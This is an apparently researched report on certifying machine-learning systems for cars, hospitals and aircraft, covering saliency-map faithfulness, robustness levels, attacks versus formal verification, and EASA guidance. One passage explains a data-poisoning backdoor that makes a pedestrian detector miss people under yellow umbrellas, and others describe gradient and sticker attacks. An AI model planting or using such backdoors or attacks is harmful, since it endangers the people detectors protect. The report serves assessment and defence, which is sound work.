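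An earlier glaucoma study, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, compared saliency maps of the optic disc with the areas that matter to doctors. There was little agreement except in glaucoma cases from the researchers' own data, where most maps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On pictures from other sources, the models were slightly less accurate and this agreement disappeared.

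When a map doesn't match an expert's marking, the map may misrepresent what the model uses, or it may correctly show that the model uses something irrelevant, such as a label that one hospital prints on its scans. A match can also mislead, because if the model relies on the label but the map highlights the lesion, the fault stays hidden. An assessor should therefore establish the map's faithfulness first, by scrambling and covering, and only then ask an expert whether the highlighted region makes medical sense.

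### What certification experts think

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people between January and March 2024 about whether explanation methods belong in certification. They found all 15 participants through their own professional networks. The participants came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland and had worked on AI certification, explanation methods or both. Five were actively researching explanation methods.

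All 15 considered explainability important for developing safe AI, but said most companies had not made it part of their normal process. They said it had helped them find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand data. They were much more critical of the idea that explanations lead end users to trust a model, since the explanation may be a second black box to them. Many used SHAP, a method for scoring the influence of each input, because it is free and easy to use, despite knowing its weaknesses. Nearly all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

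They disagreed about how much explanation methods would influence certification. One group expected little influence, because certifiers can set performance thresholds instead and because the methods are not robust or complete enough for complex systems. The other group, which included many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects should be part of it. Even this group saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still in charge.

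Two interviewees raised a problem with the division of responsibility. Certifiers have so far checked whether a maker's evidence meets the standard and assumed that it is correct. With explanation methods, an honest maker can unknowingly submit false evidence. Either the maker must guarantee that the explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier must examine how the maker produced them, which takes expertise in AI. A third interviewee, with a background in neuroscience, thought the methods could at best give justifications, like the reasons people give afterwards for choices they made by intuition.

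Fresz and colleagues doubt that more interviews with similarly informed people would have changed their findings. Interviews with road safety regulators or hospital managers might have. An earlier study at Siemens, *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023), covered a wider range of people. Its 36 interviewees included data scientists, managers, safety engineers and two certification engineers. Some wanted certifiers to test systems on secret data and ignore their internals, while others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. The interviews also indicated that safety engineers did not yet know the explainability methods, and that explanations could not support a safety claim on their own. The two studies agree closely, although both rely on opinion.

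### Explanations in a British safety file

Britain's clinical safety standards already require manufacturers and hospitals to document hazards and argue that the remaining risks are acceptable. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to those documents instead of creating new ones. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, calls this the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework. It has five checkpoints: identifying hazards, verifying and validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks, and monitoring it in use. For each checkpoint, Gigiu specifies which explanations count as evidence and which document they belong in.

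The worked example is a simulated program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each one adds across every order in which they could be introduced. Suppose the predicted risk is 10 per cent with no information, 20 with only the patient's age, 30 with only the blood lactate level, and 50 with both. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 25. Age adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15. Together, the shares account for the full 40-point rise from 10 to 50.

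In Gigiu's example, SHAP shows that the program relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. It might therefore miss patients whose sepsis looks unusual. The safety team enters this in the hazard log, the developers add data and retrain, and new SHAP results show a better balance. Clinicians then review individual cases, and regular audits check for later shifts in what the program relies on.

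An odd pattern of influence is a good reason to look for missed patients, and a log entry ensures that someone follows it up. But a better balance after retraining does not show that the program misses fewer patients. The safety team would have to count the missed patients to show that. Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" and wants them to complement tests of performance, bias and safety. Gigiu also warns that SHAP results can vary with how the software samples the data, and asks makers to report how stable their explanations are. Nobody had tried the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu proposed it.

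### Finding faults and proving safety

There is a strong case for using explanations to find faults, because false leads take little time to rule out. If a heat map suggests that the pedestrian detector reacts to zebra crossings, an engineer can edit out the stripes and see whether the detector still finds the person. If it misses the person, the team has found a fault that an accuracy figure from the same streets could not have revealed. Otherwise, the check has taken only an afternoon. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, go further and argue that explanations can support certification by making systems open to audit, but they warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation themselves.

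A clean heat map is much less useful than a suspicious one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 detectors wrongly rely on zebra crossings, and the maps look suspicious for 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Then 240 detectors (160 + 80) look suspicious, and two-thirds of them have the fault. The other 760 look clean, but 40 of them, about 5 per cent, also have it. A clean result therefore reduces the risk from one in five to one in nineteen, which is useful but far from any target for a braking system. If the maps do not depend on the model at all, as with some of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, a clean result leaves the risk at one in five.

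These figures are invented, and a certifier would need real ones before giving a clean map any definite weight. Even a perfectly faithful map would describe only the pictures someone had examined, not how often the detector misses people. Fresz and colleagues add that a dishonest maker can use established methods to produce almost any explanation it likes. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, warn that explanations which look more rigorous than they are lead to unjustified trust. They also point out that a heat map can show what a model weighs heavily but cannot justify that weighting. The justification has to come from the people who chose the data and the trade-offs, and who remain answerable for those choices.

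The German audit passed a traffic sign assistant on explainability because of a heat map. That result would be more convincing if the auditors had first scrambled the assistant and covered the highlighted areas. MM4XAI-AE could require both tests for level 3, with the similarity measure and the way of covering patches fixed in advance. The maker could run them during development, and a certifier could repeat them on pictures the maker has never seen.

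## Levels of adversarial robustness, and how they are tested

A detector's adversarial robustness determines how much someone would have to change a picture to make the detector miss a pedestrian. A heat map does not measure this, even if it faithfully shows which parts of the picture the detector relied on. In *AI Maintenance*, Chen and Das (2023) of IBM Research proposed six levels of robustness for AI models in general. They based the scale on the six levels of driving automation, which run from a car that a person drives to one that drives itself everywhere.

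| Level | What the model withstands | Example for the pedestrian detector | Tests available today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what standard training provides | Works on streets like those in its training pictures | Ordinary accuracy tests |
| 1 | Natural changes in the data | Still finds people under an unfamiliar sky | Accuracy on a representative set of pictures |
| 2 | The worst case of one risk | Finds people after an attacker has altered the pixels within a set limit | Attacks, and proofs for some networks |
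| 3 | Several selected risks | Also copes with blurred pictures and does not depend on zebra crossings | Separate tests for many risks, few joint ones |
| 4 | All known risks together | Withstands every published kind of attack and fault | No complete test |
| 5 | New risks too, in line with human values and user feedback | Works out from drivers' complaints what else it must withstand | No agreed test |

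The examples and the last column are additions to Chen and Das's definitions. They expect that a tester can check level 1 with a fixed set of pictures, whereas from level 2 onwards the tester has to search for inputs that make the model fail. Testers can therefore use existing tests for levels 1 and 2, and for part of level 3. For instance, the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) attacks a network under three definitions of a small change to the input. The paper argues that this exposes failures that a single definition would miss.

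Levels 4 and 5 are aspirations. Nobody has a complete list of known risks with a test for each, and new risks keep being found, so a model could lose level 4 just because researchers published a new attack. Chen and Das suggest no test for level 5, and a model that succeeds at the lower levels does not automatically reach it. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a network that withstands attacks need not sort pictures into categories the way people do.

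The comparison with driving levels is imperfect because those levels describe how a person and a car share the driving, and a car at a low level can still be safe. Chen and Das want to use their levels as grades, and suggest that some high-risk applications should have to reach a higher level before deployment. But they set no pass marks, so a detector that withstands attacks on 30 per cent of pictures and one that withstands them on 90 per cent could both claim level 2.

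A level 2 claim also has to specify the risk. Besides altered pixels, Chen and Das discuss backdoors, which an attacker plants in the training data. For example, the attacker might add pictures in which everyone under a yellow umbrella is labeled "no person". The trained detector then works normally, except that it fails to detect people under yellow umbrellas. A detector that withstands altered pixels could still contain such a backdoor, and a carmaker that buys the detector without its training data would have trouble noticing it.

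Chen and Das leave open who should assign the robustness level. They describe an "AI model inspector" that looks for weaknesses, repairs them, tests the model again and returns it, much as a garage services a car. They want inspections repeated because a repaired model can break again. But an inspector that has just repaired a model has a reason to call the repair a success, so for a braking system someone else should run the final test.

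### What counts as robust

Let *f*(*x*) be the label a network gives to picture *x*, and let *y* be the correct label. The network is robust at *x* within a distance ε if

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every picture *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε.

The function *d* measures how far apart two pictures are, usually by the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, an attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. "Robust accuracy" is the share of test pictures at which the network is robust in this sense.

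The label has to be correct as well as unchanged. ISO/IEC (2023) uses "stability" for the extent to which an output stays the same, so a detector that never reports a person is perfectly stable even though it misses every person.

Engineers cannot test every picture within the limit one by one, because a 640 by 480 picture has 921,600 colour values and so far too many permitted versions. The definition is also local, so a guarantee for one picture of a woman on a kerb does not cover the next picture in the data set. ISO/IEC contrasts this with global robustness, which covers all possible inputs. Engineers can specify a global property for an aircraft system whose inputs are distances and speeds, but doing so is much harder for pictures, because individual pixels mean nothing on their own.

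### Attacks can find failures but cannot rule them out

Suppose the detector's "pedestrian" score were a weighted sum of the picture's 921,600 colour values, each between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. If a tester randomly moves each value up or down by 0.03, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, which shifts the score by 0.03 × 0.001 × 921,600 = 27.6, or 960 times as much. A detector can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker who changes each value by no more than the noise did.

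Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, so attackers get these directions from the gradient, which the simplest saliency maps also use. Projected gradient descent, the attack used in the German traffic sign audit, takes a small step in the most harmful direction, brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats.

A single successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that picture, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded. Some defences make attacks fail without making the network safer. If the start-up rounds every colour value to one of four levels before the detector receives the picture, for example, most tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, and then try the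 resulting picture on the real detector.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many proposed defences relied on hidden or misleading gradients, which inflated their results until stronger attacks got around them. Researchers responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to test published networks.

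The leaderboard's largest ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. An ordinary network correctly classifies 94.78 per cent of the unaltered pictures but 0.0 per cent under attack. A well-known 2018 network trained on attacked pictures reaches 44.04 per cent under attack. The current leader, from 2024, reaches 73.71 per cent under attack and 93.68 per cent on unaltered pictures.

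The second-placed network shows why testing with a fixed set of attacks is not enough. It is the leading network with an added component that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. It scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that works around the added component when calculating gradients reduced this to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the result for the same network without the component. The apparent improvement probably came from the component interfering with AutoAttack. Another defence fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers reused altered pictures made for the network it was based on, and a third fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent.

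A real attacker would study the particular detector before designing a pattern to defeat it, so a tester has to do the same. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to individual defences, so that developers do not just learn to beat AutoAttack. In a checklist summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues also recommend using several kinds of attack and checking that each has run long enough to stop improving. The maker of a braking system should give the tester full access to the network and its defences, because otherwise a good result may only mean that the tester guessed wrongly how the defences work.

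Results are worse on harder tasks. The best network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reaches 42.66 per cent on RobustBench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* includes tests on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, with a limit of only 4/255. A network with 50.3 million parameters reached 53.6 per cent under AutoAttack and one with 104.1 million reached 49.6 per cent, so larger networks are not necessarily more robust.

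Hardening a network against attacks also usually makes it worse at its normal job. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The hardened ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the task. The exact gap is uncertain because about half of the comparisons use a similar design instead of the same one, but a loss of accuracy is serious for a braking system. If a fleet encounters 10,000 pedestrians a year and hardening lowers the detection rate from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent, the cars will fail to detect 100 more people. The hardened detector is then more dangerous unless it prevents more than 100 failures a year that attackers would have caused.

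### How a proof works, and why it can fail

Formal verification can prove that no harmful change exists within the limit. In the process ISO/IEC describes, engineers define the system and the requirement mathematically, then run a method that produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The result can be inconclusive even when the claim is true and the network is very small.

The network has one input, *x*, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. It has two neurons of a common type that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

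*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 1.2 − *x*)

The output is *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>, and the engineers want to prove that *y* is always greater than 0.6.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1, *h*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.1 and 0.3. Adding the two lowest values gives 0.5 and adding the two highest gives 0.9, so the range for *y* is 0.5 to 0.9. The lower end is below 0.6, so the method cannot prove the claim.

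But the claim is true. Both neurons stay positive over the whole range, so *y* = (*x* − 0.5) + (1.2 − *x*) = 0.7 for every permitted input. Interval arithmetic can't show this because it bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for the fact that both receive the same *x*. The output could be 0.5 only if *x* were 0.9 for the first neuron and 1.1 for the second.

One remedy is to split the range. If the engineers cut it in half and check each half separately, the lower bound rises to 0.6, which still does not prove that *y* is greater than 0.6. With four pieces, the bound rises to 0.65 and the proof succeeds. This works well for one input, and splitting each of five inputs into four pieces makes only 1,024 combinations. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each were split into four pieces, the number of combinations would have 1,850 digits.

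Another remedy is to carry the formulas through the calculation so that the two *x* terms cancel. This is easy here because neither neuron switches between zero and a positive value within the range. When a neuron switches, verification software can enclose its behaviour between two straight lines, which loses some precision, or treat the two cases separately, which can double the work. The best current tools start with straight lines and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

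Loose bounds can leave a true claim unproved, but they never make a false claim provable, provided that the software has no bugs.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early application was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft's situation and scores five possible turning advisories. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a method called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

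The same networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. The tools proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample violates the stated property but need not be a near-collision.

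The competition had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and has since grown to thirteen tools. The organisers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (93.8 per cent). The table shows its results on some of these problems.

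| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
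| VGGNet-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for the largest network in the table, partly because some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel. Although the transformers are tiny, it left more than a third of their problems open because transformers multiply and rescale their internal signals in ways that are hard to enclose between straight lines.

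These rates compare tools and do not measure the share of pictures on which a network is safe. The designers of several tests removed easy pictures beforehand, but a deliberately simple tool still settled 46 per cent of the problems in the main track. The winning team also proposed seven of the track's 24 sets of problems. The participants vote on which sets to include, which reduces the risk of bias, but a carmaker should not expect the same success rate on its own detector.

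Results for complete test sets are less encouraging. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six networks whose training made them easier to verify, each checked on 10,000 pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best network was provably robust on 35.49 per cent of the pictures and classified 57.19 per cent correctly without any attack. With a limit of 2/255, the best was provably robust on 66.04 per cent. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier ran out of time on about 5 per cent of all checks.

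The leaderboard's 73.71 per cent under attack and the proved 35.49 per cent mean different things. An attack result is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, since a better attack might lower it, while a proved result is a lower limit, since a better verifier might raise it. For one small network from 2020, RobustBench lists 32.64 per cent under attack and 32.24 per cent proved, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But that network classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. So far, developers have had to choose between a very accurate network that has withstood known attacks and a much less accurate one with a proof.

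### Can anyone trust the verifier?

A proof is reliable only if the software that produced it is reliable. In the competition, the tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers catch a false proof when another tool finds a genuine counterexample, or when they know the answer in advance. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The designers warn that the test may fail to reveal faulty verifiers, because they had filtered out most pictures that attacks could defeat. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so anyone relying on its 200 proofs should check them first.

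Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that other software can check. This would matter even more as AI writes the verifiers. Two researchers had an AI coding agent write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and it settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. An assessor who had to read its code would find it too complicated to follow, but with a checkable proof, it would not matter who or what wrote the code.

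Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in the car rounds every number, so a result close to the limit can differ in the car. The competition checks networks on their own, and a proof about single pictures cannot show that a car will stop in time, because braking changes what the camera sees next. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate contest for systems like this, in which a network's output affects its next input.

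### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The international standards on the robustness of neural networks follow the division between testing and proof. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that surveys existing methods, which CEN-CENELEC adopted in Europe as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still under development. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025, and voting on it closed in April 2026.

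The draft of Part 3 would require a maker to describe the intended domain, list the disturbances the network should withstand, and justify a pass mark for each before testing begins. Testers would then examine the disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as rain at dusk. The draft also advises rechecking the network after converting it for different hardware. This procedure is sound and would prevent a maker from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results.

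However, the draft lets the maker set the pass marks. It also lets the maker judge robustness by how much performance drops under a disturbance, which can mislead. If the permitted drop is two percentage points, a detector that goes from finding 99.5 per cent of people to finding 97 per cent in the rain fails. One that goes from 80 to 79 per cent passes, although it misses seven times as many people in the rain. A maker of braking systems should therefore also have to meet an absolute minimum in the rain.

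The draft's two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness recommend counting errors under a fixed maximum change and name some attacks, including projected gradient descent, but do not require an attack designed for the particular defence. A maker with a rounding step like the start-up's could follow these recommendations and get an excellent result. This is one reason to think the low auditability scores Berghoff and colleagues gave robustness in 2022 would not rise much if the draft took effect unchanged. It also leaves open what evidence an aircraft maker's regulator will accept, a question the European MLEAP project has examined.

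### Stickers, rain and broken sensors

Critics object that few people who want to fool a car will be able to adjust every pixel by a few steps. A sticker changes only a small part of the picture, but by as much as the attacker likes. In a 640 by 480 picture, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers less than 1 per cent of the area, but many of its colour values may change by 100 steps or more. A proof that covers changes of up to 8 steps therefore does not cover a sticker, a raindrop on the lens or a row of dead pixels.

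Physical experiments support the objection. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The network they attacked misread the sign as a speed limit in 84.8 per cent of the frames. Natural changes can also cause errors without an attacker. One of the traffic sign networks in the verification competition classified 96.45 per cent of German signs correctly, but only 88.17 per cent of Belgian and 81.50 per cent of Chinese ones, even though its developers had kept only the types of sign that Germany also has.

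Results for one kind of input change are also a poor guide to results for another. The traffic sign assistant in the German audit did far worse under a pixel attack than in heavy rain, and an auditor who had run only one of these tests could not have predicted the result of the other.

In principle, robustness can be defined with any distance, including one measured in metres or degrees. In one set of competition problems, a camera moves slightly indoors and the network has to keep recognising the object. The best tools settled 99 of 100 cases and proved robustness in 93 of them. But the permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second. Nobody could use proofs about such small movements to approve a braking system.

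A more promising approach is to use a second network to generate the images. The competition includes networks that generate camera views of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly for every combination of those numbers within a small range. With so few inputs, the winner settled 20 of 21 problems, though 12 of those answers were counterexamples. A similar generator for rain could let engineers prove how a network behaves in rain, but the proof would not cover effects the generator never produces, such as drops on the lens if it leaves them out.

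*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published physical attacks on traffic sign systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but overall they succeeded far less often than the academic literature suggested. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign once they have recognised it, so an attack has to keep working during the whole approach. The rest of a system can therefore protect a weak network, and an assessor needs to test the car as well as the network. Stored detections can be less useful for pedestrians, because people move and a car may have only a second to detect them.

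Pixel tests are still worth running because they are cheap and a bad result is informative. The winning tool found successful pixel changes in 36 of the 45 traffic sign problems and could not prove robustness in any. A maker who sees such a result knows that the network depends on details no driver would notice, and can look for the cause before paying for trials on a wet test track. A good result supports a much narrower conclusion, and the maker should state its limits. For the pedestrian detector, the maker might report the share of pictures that withstood a tailored attack at 4/255, the largest printed pattern that failed to hide a person in track trials, and the detection rate in a stated intensity of rain. A carmaker could compare two suppliers on those three figures, which it could not do if both only claimed level 3.

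## Aviation: from AI levels to certification evidence

In Europe, aircraft designs need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which also writes rules for airports, air traffic control and pilot training. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, produces the evidence and EASA examines it, although aviation regulators delegate part of the examination to manufacturers. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, extended it in March 2024 and proposed a further extension in June 2026. The guidance sorts systems into numbered AI levels based on how much a human still does, not on how mature the system is.

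### What the AI levels grade

Suppose the start-up adapts its pedestrian detector to find runways in images from an aircraft's nose camera. The table shows how the four levels that EASA (2026) described to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities would apply to this product.

| Level | Name | What the human does | The runway camera at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Has no direct contact with the AI, which works in the background | Logs how clearly each runway showed up |
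| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | Makes the decisions, with help from the AI | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Cooperation or collaboration | Oversees the AI, which takes some decisions or actions itself | Steers towards the centreline while the pilot watches and can take over |
| 3 | Advanced automation | Intervenes rarely or never during operation | Lands an uncrewed cargo aircraft |

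Levels 1 to 3 each have two sublevels. A human can still override the system at 3A but not at 3B, according to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Mitchell adds that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects the first 3B approvals around 2050.

Good performance does not raise a system's level. A network trained last week to land a drone is already at level 3, while a system that outlines the runway stays at level 1 even after ten years of faultless service.

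The AI level also does not determine how dangerous a failure would be. Aviation engineers grade criticality separately with a development assurance level, which runs from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, through C for major effects and D for minor ones, to E for no effect on safety. A wrong runway outline on the display is a nuisance if the pilot can see the runway, but in fog, with nothing else to go by, it could lead to the loss of the aircraft, even though the AI level is the same. Conversely, a level 2 system that retunes the radio while the pilot watches might do little harm when it fails.

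Every applicant starts by describing the system and analysing its safety, security and ethical risks. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, explains that applicants always do this analysis in full. The AI level and the criticality determine how much they must do in three other areas: assurance of the AI itself, design for its human users, and control of the remaining risks. For the runway outline, the start-up would have to show that pilots understand the display. If the camera also steered, at level 2, the start-up would have to show that pilots notice a mistake and take over in time. If a failure would have major instead of minor effects, the start-up would need stronger evidence about the network, even if the pilot's role stayed the same.

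Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially accept no learned component at level A or B. The fog version of the runway outline would therefore be rejected regardless of its test results. The engineers add that being a small part of a larger system does not relax the requirements for a learned component.

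### Learning assurance, step by step

Conventional aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace code back to a written requirement, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Code coverage, a common measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, also fails. It measures how much of the code the tests have run, but a single image activates every neuron in a network to some degree, so one test can score 100 per cent.

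EASA's learning assurance is a set of planned steps to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The applicant must also show that the component performs as required, is robust to disturbances and generalises, which means it works on inputs that were not in its training data.

Developers begin by defining the conditions of use. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, derives the component's domain from the system's domain for a collision-avoidance system. Developers describe how people will use the system, state its operating conditions, divide its function into parts, and work out what inputs the learned component will receive.

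For the runway camera, the operational domain might include approaches to runways 45 metres wide, from 3 kilometres out to 1 kilometre. At 3 kilometres, such a runway spans about 0.86 degrees. If the camera records 30 pixels per degree, the runway is about 26 pixels wide at that distance and about 77 pixels wide at 1 kilometre. The network's design domain therefore has to include runways between 26 and 77 pixels wide, along with ranges for brightness, contrast and camera angle. Stating the limits in these terms lets a data engineer check a folder of pictures against them.

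The data have to be complete, covering the whole design domain, and representative, matching the proportions of real use. These aims can conflict. If 1 per cent of landings are on wet runways at dusk, a representative set of 10,000 test pictures contains only 100 pictures of such landings. A detector that finds the runway in all 100 could still miss it nearly 3 per cent of the time in those conditions. The start-up would need extra pictures of wet runways at dusk, and should report those results separately so they do not distort the overall rate. Applicants also have to check the labels, record where the data came from and keep the training and test sets independent.

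Training takes place on the ground, and the model does not change in flight. Halldale quotes EASA as ruling out continuous learning during operation, so each update must be a controlled, documented change. The start-up must be able to trace how it produced a given version, from the raw pictures to the final weights. If it wants credit for its training software reliably producing safe models, it must also qualify that software. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on the training software as little as possible.

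The trained model then has to pass verification on independent data. One objective calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, and here the choice of method can decide the result. Suppose the requirement is a miss rate below 1 per cent, and the detector misses the runway in 50 of 10,000 independent test pictures, or 0.5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound, gives

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*),

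where *n* is the number of pictures and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5 per cent, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. The bound is then 1.7 per cent, so the start-up has not shown that it meets the requirement. An exact calculation, which uses the fact that each picture is either a hit or a miss, gives 0.63 per cent, and the detector passes. Applicant and regulator should therefore agree on the calculation before the test.

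Both calculations assume that the test pictures resemble pictures taken on real flights. Other bounds use the training results and the complexity of the network instead of separate test pictures. For large networks, these bounds often exceed 100 per cent and so guarantee nothing.

EASA's research project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) was supposed to help with such choices. It examined methods and tools for generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. In 2024 EASA planned to use the results to specify acceptable ways of meeting the objectives. In its 2026 summary, the agency calls the three topics "central to making AI assurance practicable" but gives no results for them and doesn't recommend a particular bound or a minimum amount of data. An applicant who relied on that summary would still have to negotiate both.

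After verification, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and document every change they make. They then have to verify the converted model, because the earlier evidence covers only the model before conversion.

### Explanations and robustness

EASA wants explanations to be understandable, reliable, relevant, suitably detailed and well timed. A pilot on final approach may need only a warning that low sun has made the outline unreliable. EASA calls this operational explainability. The engineer who has to find out why needs technical information about the model, as does the certifier, and EASA calls this development explainability. Applicants must also make the system record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigation.

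Applicants may use techniques such as heat maps, but an assessor would first have to check that the maps are faithful to the model. Where the model's logic remains partly opaque, EASA expects additional safety measures. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that humans must remain the sole decision-makers.

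Taken literally, the first demand would exclude most image-recognition networks, and the second would exclude level 2. But the pilots' concern about oversight is reasonable. If the runway camera system steers smoothly on a thousand approaches, the pilot may be slow to react when it fails on the next one. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For the runway camera, a separate check against satellite navigation might protect the aircraft better than an explanation that a pilot has four seconds to read.

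The applicant defines suitable robustness measures and tests the model under all foreseeable conditions, including slight disturbances and abnormal situations. The applicant has some of the same freedom as under the ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing, but here a regulator reviews the applicant's choice. This review helps only if the regulator's staff know enough to object. EASA advises other authorities to consider what expertise, test evidence and audit access they need to review such choices.

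### A draft standard with two cycles

Applicants also need a detailed standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic will accept. In 2019 the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, set up a joint committee to write one, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a first issue limited to models that learn from labelled examples, do not change in use, and have a development assurance level of C or lower. Security and human factors are outside its scope.

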